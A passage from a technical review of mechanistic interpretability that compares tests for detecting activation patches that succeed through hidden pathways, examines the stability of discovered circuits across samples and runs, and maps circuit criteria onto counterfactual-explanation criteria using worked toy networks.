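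Grant and colleagues proposed another test, which isolates the part of a patched state that departs from nearby natural states, adds it to other natural states, and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen compared detectors in a small synthetic network, setting each one's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At those thresholds, Grant and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless cases, while nearest-neighbour distance wrongly flagged 95%. But in the language models, the test's AUROC among successful patches ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

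### Clamping what comes after the patch

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patched site. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts, and record the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes at the last position for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Run the patch, and note the answer and the logit difference.
3. Run the patch again, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for natural runs that give the same answer. Work through the layers in order, so that each one receives the corrected output of those before it.
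4. Measure how much of the logit difference has disappeared.

They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC):

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}}))}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

If the logit difference falls from +2 to −1 and the typical size in natural runs is 4, the contribution is 3/4. A change that has no effect on later layers scores 0. In the three-number network, the same idea gives the correct result for both patches. Clamping $h_2$ to its natural value of 0 reduces the output of the disputed patch from 5 to 1, while the patch on $h_3$ still gives 5 because $h_3$ naturally takes that value.

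This test's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed pathways for every model and task. Liu and Chen treat these results as a check that the test works, since those pathways push individual neurons outside their natural ranges, which is what the test is designed to detect. For silent pathways, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how they determined the right answer.

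In-range pathways are more informative. They resemble the nineteen-year-old loan applicant with thirty years of employment. Each value is common, but the two can't occur together. To detect such combinations, Liu and Chen tried a variant of the test that moves each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural states, then clamps them. The table gives the AUROC among successful patches with in-range pathways.

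| Model | Task | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
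| Qwen2.5-7B | agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps in most cases, but no detector reliably beat guessing on Qwen's gender task. A researcher can't tell in advance whether her own model and task are more like Qwen's case or Pythia-1.4B's.

The scores are also less precise than they look. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and clamping's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention or another token.

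### Searching for a direction tends to find the pathway

Because DAS searches for a direction that gives the intended answer, it can find hidden pathways even when researchers aren't looking for them. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways in place, 81% to 100% of its successes were pathway-dominated. A high success rate in these tests was therefore not evidence of how the model normally chooses a pronoun.

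The results for agreement were more mixed. With these three kinds, at most 7% of successes were pathway-dominated in GPT-2, compared with 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen think DAS uses a planted pathway when it is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism. DAS relied less on in-range pathways, which are the hardest to detect. They accounted for 6% to 38% of its successes across both tasks.

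In another experiment, Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which the site's states vary most, as well as the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If the real information lies in those directions, any success must come from other directions. On the gender task with the three more visible kinds of pathway, this restricted DAS still changed the answer in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on the model, and most of its successes were pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen see this as a controlled demonstration of Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

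### Models without planted pathways

The benchmark shows what happens when a hidden pathway exists, but not how often trained models contain one that a patch can activate. Liu and Chen therefore also ran the clamping test on the unmodified models and counted the successes that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that unusual neuron activity supplies more than a typical natural margin. For three of the four models, they added the "John and Mary" task.

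For standard interventions (whole-vector patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS), the share of such successes was at most 0.8% in any model and task. This suggests that these interventions rarely succeed by pushing single neurons outside their natural ranges, but it is much weaker evidence that they avoid unusual combinations of activations. In the models with planted pathways, the same cut-off flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was silent, hijack or distributed, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range.

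Restricted DAS gave different results in different models. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the direction that DAS had already found. The method then had 2,232 successes, and none scored above 1. This supports one of Wu and colleagues' points, because it suggests that the real information extends over more directions than a researcher might exclude, so a second direction that works isn't necessarily an illusion.

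In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task (about 32%) scored above 1, and the share was 30% with four directions of variation excluded. All of these cases occurred at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their natural range. They are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, since nobody knows the right answer in an unmodified model. Clamping can also exaggerate how much a decision depends on the unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself.

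In these experiments, "natural" means within the range of activations seen on a few sentence templates. A neuron's value could fall outside its range on the king and queen sentences but be normal for a recipe or a legal contract. The narrow reference is appropriate for claims about how the model handles those sentences, but a researcher making a claim about the model in general needs a broader sample of text, and some of the apparent divergence may disappear with that sample.

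### Keeping patches close to natural states

Grant and colleagues prefer to prevent divergence. They cite earlier work that confines counterfactual explanations to the data manifold, the region where real cases lie, and apply a related idea to DAS. Suppose a patch should produce a state that represents "queen" in an otherwise unchanged sentence. They take natural states that already have this combination of values and average them, which gives what they call a counterfactual latent vector, $h_{CL}$. They then train DAS with an additional penalty for patched states $\hat{h}$ that are far from it:

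$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without making DAS less accurate. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual training objective with the penalty, applied only along the directions that DAS had found. The earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9% compared with 99.7%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes held out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on these classes.

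This is evidence that divergence can matter in practice, but it comes only from a simple synthetic setting. The method also needs natural examples of the right combination, and the language-model dataset contained so few that Grant and colleagues had to generate more. The penalty reduces all divergence, whether harmless or pernicious, so a small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway.

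Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. In GPT-2, on the gender task with the three more visible kinds of pathway, the penalty lowered the success rate of ordinary DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%, and the share of successes that were pathway-dominated fell from nearly all to under 5%. Restricted DAS had fewer successes with the penalty, but at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated, so a penalty doesn't make successes trustworthy when the search can't reach the real mechanism.

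When the aim is to remove a component, a different remedy is to replace its value with a learned constant. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish between damage from deleting information the model needed and damage from introducing false information, which they call spoofing. The false information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the rest of the network's state in a way the model never encountered in training. The learned constant is meant to reduce spoofing. On the "John and Mary" task, replacing the median component this way did 11% as much damage as setting it to zero, 33% as much as using its mean and 18% as much as resampling it.

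Li and Janson attribute the additional damage under the older methods to spoofing, because all of these replacements remove the same information about the input. If they are right, most of the effect those methods measured for a typical component had little to do with the information it carried. But a learned constant isn't necessarily a natural state, since it is chosen to preserve the output, whether or not it resembles anything the component normally produces.

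Some safeguards use only the patched site. Liu and Chen describe a method by Luo and colleagues that trains a diffusion model (the kind behind many image generators) on a network's activations, then uses it to move altered activations back towards natural ones. Another safeguard is part of *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patched activations that are far from natural ones by Mahalanobis distance, and labels the flagged ones harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large.

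Nadaf calls this a partial mitigation, and Liu and Chen's results suggest why it can only be partial. A genuine patch is labelled "pernicious" if it moves the activation far and changes the answer, and a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism gets no warning if it stays close to the natural states.

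## How many different patches should support one claim?

A researcher can score a single patch for validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, but can judge diversity only across a set of patches. Diverse counterfactual explanations give a loan applicant a choice. If she can't raise her income, for example, she may be able to save more. Diversity serves other purposes for a researcher.

One use of variety is to test a claim on many source prompts. If patching from "The Louvre is in" suggests that a layer handles the landmark, patching from differently worded sentences about other landmarks shows whether this holds beyond one contrast. The claim is better supported if these different prompts give similar results.

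Variety among circuits, by contrast, weakens a claim about the mechanism. If several circuits for the same behaviour pass the same tests, the evidence doesn't single out one explanation.

### Looking for the prompts where a circuit fails

Researchers usually report how well a circuit does on average. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, instead looked for the pairs of base and source prompts on which three published circuits did worst. They ran each circuit on a million pairs, with everything outside it taking its activations from the source prompt. They then compared the circuit's probabilities for the next token with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

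$$D = \sum_t M(t) \ln \frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

Here $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. The divergence is 0 if these probabilities are equal for every token. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 1%, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

One version of the test used the original datasets' pairing, in which both "John and Mary" sentences in a pair had the same place and object. The divergences were as follows.

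| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object ("John and Mary") | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit held up well. The indirect-object circuit's worst divergence was about 15 times its average, and it occurred on sentences that look ordinary. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list ten bad cases for this version, and in each one the model gave the right name while the circuit repeated the subject's name. For example, one sentence about Stephen and Jacob ends "Jacob gave a necklace to", and the circuit answered "Jacob" instead of "Stephen".

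Eight of these ten sentences involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although the dataset has five other objects. Perhaps parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears, as they suggest. This is a guess, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' later finding that the object word affects the model's errors. The wording may matter too, since all ten sentences say the two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere.

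Another version paired base and source prompts at random. The reported divergences were much larger, but they are hard to reconcile with the logits listed beside them, which in several cases favor the same answer for the circuit and the model. The circuit's answers are still informative. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs had the same source prompt, a function with an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit answered "file", which does not appear in the base prompt. A researcher would miss this problem without that source prompt, but would get a very poor impression of the circuit from using it alone.

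uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many pairs a researcher needs. Suppose a circuit stays within some tolerance on 59 pairs drawn at random. If it failed on more than 5% of all such pairs, the chance of seeing no failure would be less than $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.9%. So 59 successes give roughly 95% confidence that the circuit works on at least 95% of pairs. Rarer failures take far more. Their estimate for the 99.9th percentile is about 31,000 pairs, at 99.9% confidence. These guarantees cover only the distribution that the pairs came from, and they don't limit how badly the circuit does on the remaining pairs.

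An extreme score on one prompt doesn't always mean that a circuit has failed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces many such scores to small denominators, which probably also inflated Miller and colleagues' percentages. This defence doesn't apply to the indirect-object circuit here, because the divergence has no such denominator and the circuit produced the wrong person's name.

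### Varying the sample and the wording

The prompts also affect which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the effect of patching a component as a random variable. If $S(e, x, x')$ is the effect of patching component $e$ in base prompt $x$ from source prompt $x'$, the quantity of interest is its average over the whole distribution of pairs:

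$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x')}\left[S(e, x, x')\right]$$

A researcher estimates this average from a sample and keeps the components that score highest, so a modest change in the estimate can change the circuit. For example, a hypothetical head has effects of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.1 on four pairs. Its average is 0.4, so it passes a cut-off of 0.3. If another sample contained the first pair once, the third twice and the fourth once, the average would be 0.25 and the head would be excluded.

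Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples, with replacement, from the same set of prompts and reran the circuit search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the strength of the noise that corrupted them, and changed the search settings. They covered three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Approximations such as attribution patching caused only part of the instability. When the researchers computed the exact effect of every connection on the "John and Mary" task, the effects still varied widely from prompt to prompt.

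More prompts, or a better way of scoring connections, can reduce the part of this variation that comes from sampling. Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose a method that measures gradients at several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs, and weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. The standard method weights every step equally. To compare circuits, they use the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from the new method overlapped at least as much as those from the standard one, and often more.

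But a prompt's wording can change the circuit. They also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. Adding more prompts from one template would therefore make the answer for that template more precise but wouldn't reveal the other group. They doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can word it in countless ways.

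### Many explanations for one small network

Even testing a network on every possible input doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or". The function has only four possible inputs, apart from some noise added in training, and the network is small enough for researchers to try every circuit.

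They found 85 circuits that each reproduce the function perfectly when run alone. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its variables. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so even when a hypothesis predicts every swap correctly, a different hypothesis may predict them equally well.

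The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

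Some of these circuits probably differ only by parts that do nothing, since the search didn't require a circuit to be minimal. The completeness test would also reject a circuit that left out a working duplicate. But choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra node should be enough to reject another explanation.

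How much it matters that several explanations fit depends on the claim. Any explanation that works is enough for predicting or controlling the output. But a researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm needs a reason to reject the others, and testing more prompts can't provide one if every explanation already fits all the inputs.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Trained language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can repeat an ordinary search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target.

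They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed all four. For each condition, they drew three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, a search that removes a connection if patching it barely changes the output. Repeating this on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

In Pythia-1.4B, the condition made a real difference to the circuits' structure, but a small one compared with the difference between runs. Two circuits from different conditions had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, which made them look specialised, but two circuits from different draws of the same condition had an index of only 0.385.

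Makou and colleagues tested whether the structural differences mattered by running circuits found under one condition on prompts from another. The simplest version of this transfer test is hard to interpret. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. This gap could reflect specialisation, but Makou and colleagues favour the explanation that the rare-word circuits were just larger.

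A more careful version separates the connections that are specific to one condition:

1. Take the strict core, which consists of the connections that appear under all five conditions.
2. Add the connections that appear under only one condition, such as rare words.
3. Measure how much they raise accuracy on prompts from that condition, and how much they raise it on prompts from the others.

Transfer efficiency is the ratio of the two gains:

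$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the connections' own condition}}$$

The ratio should be close to 0 if the connections help only with rare words, and close to 1 if they help with copying in general. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the connections' own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The lowest ratio was 0.81, in the 70-million-parameter model, which often fails at the task anyway.

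The connections shared across the circuits were also nearly sufficient when "shared" was defined loosely. A core of connections found under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. We would expect this if several connections can do the same job and the search keeps some of them more or less by chance.

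Makou and colleagues built a positive control to check that their transfer test could detect a difference. They trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, switching off attention heads damaged only the copying, and switching off MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model. The same search and tests gave a transfer efficiency of −0.06 between the rules, meaning that connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

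This shows that the method can detect a large difference between mechanisms, but not that it would detect a subtler one in a model that wasn't designed to have two mechanisms. Repeating the experiment on subject–verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99, although in one of the five models the circuits did slightly but significantly better on their own condition.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

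A circuit's score also depends on how strictly the test enforces its boundaries. Suppose an attention head sends its output to three later components, and the circuit contains only one of these connections. Edge-level evaluation lets that connection carry the head's normal output and replaces what the other two carry. Source-level evaluation leaves all three connections intact, because the head is the source of at least one connection in the circuit. ("Source" here means the component where a connection starts, not the source prompt.)

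Source-level evaluation thus gives a circuit credit for connections that the search removed. Makou and colleagues scored the strict core both ways. In Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an increase of 85 percentage points. The smallest increase, in the 70-million-parameter model, was 22 points. At source level, a badly incomplete circuit can look almost perfect, and circuits that keep different connections from the same heads look the same.

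The finer test doesn't always give the lower score, as Miller and colleagues' results for the "John and Mary" circuit showed. The gap therefore has to be measured for each circuit, and comparing two circuits requires evaluating both in the same way.

### Scoring function instead of structure

These results show what would happen if researchers applied a diversity score to circuits without adapting it. If DiCE's determinant used the Jaccard index $J$ as the similarity between two circuits, the pair's diversity would be $1 - J^2$. The table compares this score with transfer in the experiments by Makou and colleagues, where 1 means complete transfer. For two runs under the same condition, transfer is the circuit's accuracy on the other run's prompts divided by its accuracy on its own run's prompts.

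| Pair of circuits | Jaccard index | Structural diversity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, same condition, two runs | 0.385 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Pythia-1.4B, different conditions | 0.366 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Positive control, same rule, two runs | 0.789 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Positive control, different rules | 0.211 | 0.96 | −0.06 |

Running the search twice under the same condition in Pythia-1.4B gives a diversity of 0.85, not far below the 0.96 for two rules that use different parts. A researcher could therefore get a high score by using a less stable search. Transfer separates the cases correctly, so a useful diversity score has to measure differences in what circuits do.

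Repeated runs still help find the stable part of a circuit. Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. For models with a billion parameters or more, they recommend at least five. However, the runs don't count as independent confirmations of a mechanism.

### What transfer tests can miss

Transfer tests compare answers, so they can't distinguish one mechanism from two that always give the same answers. The two algorithms for "exclusive or", for example, would transfer perfectly. Makou and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with the model having several independent pathways but don't demonstrate it. The "One Mechanism" in their title therefore also goes further than transfer alone can support. They do have some evidence against a completely separate backup, because removing any of the 75 circuits reduced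 accuracy to less than 0.5%.

They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different conditions. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. However, this figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, usually close to the output. The state may already contain the answer by then, in which case the swap would work however the model had computed it.

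The test could also miss small advantages. Depending on the model, an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The connections helped their own condition slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute this to resampling, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros. But in the three largest models, zeros left almost no gain on any condition, so there was hardly anything to compare. With means, the advantage in those models was two to four times as large as with resampling, though not statistically significant. The connections may therefore still be weakly specialised.

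The search also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once. If the model uses the same connection at different positions for rare and common words, the transferred circuit includes it at both, and the test misses the difference. The test also can't detect when one head carries different information under different conditions, which other researchers have reported for the "John and Mary" task.

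Finally, a transfer test covers only the conditions its designers chose. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of circuits for different templates. All five conditions in the transfer test used the same arrangement of words, so their agreement doesn't show whether those two groups are interchangeable as well.

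## What does each set of criteria catch that the other misses?

The five criteria for counterfactual explanations apply to a patch, which is an experiment on a network, while faithfulness, completeness and minimality apply to a circuit, which is a hypothesis about how the network works. Of the five, only validity and sparsity have rough counterparts among the circuit criteria.

| Criterion | What it scores | Nearest counterpart | Where the match fails, or why there is none |
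|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | one patched run | faithfulness | A valid patch changes the answer, while a faithful circuit preserves it |
| Sparsity | the components replaced in one patch | minimality | The fewest components that break a behaviour need not belong to the smallest circuit that produces it |
| Proximity | one patched state | none | A circuit has no original state to stay close to |
| Plausibility | one patched state | none | A circuit can score well even if the test puts the network in unnatural states |
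| Diversity | a set of patches | none | The circuit criteria score one circuit at a time |
| Completeness | a subgraph | none | A single patch doesn't claim to involve everything the model uses |

Interchange intervention accuracy is closer to validity, because a swap often has to change the output to count as a success. But it scores a hypothesis about a site rather than a single patch. The competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* evaluates this kind of success separately from faithfulness, with one track for circuits and another for sites that hold a variable.

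The names of the criteria can be misleading. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, use a score for counterfactual explanations that they call completeness. They first rank the features by SHAP, a method that credits each feature with its average effect across different combinations of the others. The score is then

$$\frac{\text{total importance of the top five features that the counterfactual changes}}{\text{total importance of the top five features}}$$

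If income has 50% of this importance and savings have 30%, advice to change only income scores 0.5, and advice to change both scores 0.8. Longer explanations score higher, so the score conflicts with sparsity, much as completeness conflicts with minimality in circuits. The score could also be adapted to circuits. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, SHAP gives each of them half the credit for the output, so a circuit that contained only one of them would score 0.5, showing that something was missing.

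### Two patches with the same scores

One of Grant and colleagues' toy networks is small enough to score by hand on both lists. The activation at the patched site consists of four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, which feed three units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the total is positive and "class B" if it is zero. Natural inputs produce only four states.

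| State | Activation | Units | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |

Unit 3 is inactive on all four inputs. To patch the network, the experimenter subtracts the average class-B state, (0, 0, 1, 0.5), from the average class-A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). She adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to both B1 and B2, and both answers change to A. The last column of the next table shows another patch on B1, which replaces only $h_1$ and produces exactly A1's state.

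| | B1 plus the difference | B2 plus the difference | B1 with $h_1$ replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched state | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Units | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) |
| Answer | A | A | A |
| Distance moved | 0.866 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Numbers changed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Distance to nearest class-A state | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |

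The two mean-difference patches tie on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. But the patch on B1 works only through unit 3, a hidden pathway, while the patch on B2 gives all three units the same values as A1, so anything computed from them is what it would be on a natural input. If validity is a matter of degree, the misleading patch on B1 looks better, with a total of 0.5 against 0.25 for the patch on B2.

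Proximity can also favour a misleading patch over a good one. The misleading patch, which adds the difference to B1, moves the state by 0.866, while the good one, which replaces $h_1$, moves it by 1. If both are shortened until they only just work, the misleading patch still relies on unit 3 and still moves the state less, by about 0.58 compared with about 0.67. Which patch counts as closer also depends on how the researcher measures distance. *CEL* uses ordinary Euclidean distance for continuous features, which favours the misleading patch. Liedeker and colleagues add up the absolute changes, which favours the good one.

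Replacing $h_1$ scores better on both sparsity and plausibility, so a researcher who used the whole list of criteria would have some warning. Whether that warning is enough again depends on the distance measure. Suppose she discards every patch that another patch beats or matches on all criteria, as Stępka and colleagues do with counterfactuals. She would keep the misleading patch under Euclidean distance, but discard it if she measured distance by absolute changes and validity as yes or no.

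Stricter plausibility criteria don't distinguish the two mean-difference patches either. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) divides decision changes into supported flips, which end in regions with enough real cases of the new class, and unsupported flips, which don't. The patches on B1 and B2 end equally far from the natural class-A states, so a rule based on this distance would accept both or reject both.

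Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. They point out that the flip then disappears for the patch on B1, and take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the flip. But both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0, so the check also removes the harmless flip. The check fails because a mixture of two class-A states isn't necessarily class A in this network.

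### What the circuit adds

A circuit made up of units 1 and 2 gets a perfect score on natural inputs. Unit 3 is always 0 on these inputs, so replacing it with zero, its mean or a resampled value changes nothing. The circuit is faithful because its output always equals the network's. It is complete because the two outputs stay equal when the researcher removes unit 1, unit 2 or both from the circuit and the network. It is minimal because removing either unit lowers the average total for class A, from 0.375 to 0.25 without unit 1 and to 0.125 without unit 2.

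The researcher can't learn anything about the patch on B1 from these perfect scores. Minimality would even require her to leave out unit 3, the only unit that explains why this patch works. But she can use the circuit to tell the two patches apart, which she couldn't do with four of the counterfactual criteria. If she runs the patched state from B1 through units 1 and 2 alone, the total is 0 and the flip disappears. The patched state from B2 still gives 0.25.

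A real circuit is a less reliable standard because it may omit a backup head that the model uses on natural inputs. A patch that works through that head would then wrongly seem to rely on a hidden pathway.

Plausibility can in turn catch problems with a circuit test. Suppose a researcher claims that $h_1$ and $h_2$ alone determine the class, and tests this by setting $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero. The network still gives the right answer for all four natural inputs, so the circuit looks perfect if she only counts correct answers. But $h_3$ is 1 in every natural state, and setting it to zero activates unit 3, which raises the total from 0.25 to 1.25 for A1 and from 0.5 to 1.5 for A2. A plausibility check would flag the test, because each state is now a distance of 1 from the nearest natural one. Her claim still holds when she keeps $h_3$ at 1, but the original test would have made her greatly overestimate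 the effect of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

### Trying the patches in another context

Diversity can separate the two mean-difference patches if the researcher varies the context in which she tests them. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer and a number $c$ that comes from the surrounding context:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{A} &= u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3 \\ \text{B} &= 0.25 \\ \text{C} &= u_3 + c - 1 \end{aligned}$$

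The highest value determines the answer, and A wins ties. When $c$ is 0, both patches still produce A. When $c$ is 1, the patch on B2 still produces A, as the natural state A1 does, but the patch on B1 produces C with a value of 0.5. The patch on B1 had changed unit 3 in a way that can lead to C, but this didn't affect the answer in the original context.

The researcher would notice this only if she happened to try a value of $c$ between 0.75 and 1.25. DiCE's diversity formula wouldn't lead her to try one, because it measures how far apart the counterfactuals are, and she needs to vary the setting in which she runs the same patch. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions for this kind of sensitivity to context, but admit that checking every context isn't feasible.

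The network's weights were chosen to produce these problems. It proves that different mechanisms can produce equal scores, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained models. Distance also failed to identify patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism in language models with planted pathways, so the problem at least isn't confined to networks with three units.

### A revised list for images

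Researchers working on counterfactual images have also found the usual criteria too weak. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with three requirements from a 1993 paper on expert systems. Fidelity means the change is plausible and the classifier responds to it robustly. Understandability means few meaningful features change, and sufficiency means the user gets several different counterfactuals. The paper drops proximity as a goal in itself because the smallest change that flips a decision may exploit a quirk of the classifier, even if the resulting image looks natural.

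One test of fidelity is to train a copy of the classifier from a different random starting point and count how many of the changes that flip the original's decision also flip the copy's. In one experiment, photographs of faces had a small added copyright tag that correlated with smiling. The existing method DiME flipped the classifier's decision for 88.5% of images, but only 12.4% of those flips worked on the copy. Without the tag, it flipped the decision for 100% of images, and 91% of those flips worked on the copy. Validity, the share of images whose decision flips, can therefore be close to meaningless on some datasets even though it is informative on others.

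Their own method changed the decision for 94% of the tagged images, and every flip worked on the copy. This comparison probably favors their method, because it searches for counterfactuals using another trained copy of the classifier, so its results are likely to suit copies in general. In a second test, which is harder to dismiss, they used the counterfactuals to retrain the classifier to rely less on the tag and measured how many of its errors disappeared. Their method removed 69.6% of the errors, compared with 3% for DiME.

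A researcher could adapt the copy test to patching by training a copy of the layers above the patched site on natural activations. In the toy network, nothing in this training would lead the copy to learn unit 3. If it learned only units 1 and 2, the patch on B2 would still work and the patch on B1 would fail. But training on natural activations doesn't constrain how the copy responds to unnatural ones, so a good patch might fail in the copy, or the copy might develop a hidden pathway of its own.

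In the follow-up with learned dictionaries, Bender, Kunz and colleagues add another condition, counting a flip only if the finished image changes the real classifier's decision and they can confirm that the edit moved the intended component. An equivalent check for patches would test whether the patched activation carries the variable's new value and leaves other variables unchanged.

Using more scores doesn't necessarily improve a judgment. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations and compared the ratings with seven automatic scores. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets, and combining more scores often made predictions of new ratings less accurate. The samples were only large enough to detect strong relationships, and people's ratings aren't the right standard for patches, but the result is still evidence against assuming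 that every added score helps.

### Judging the whole explanation

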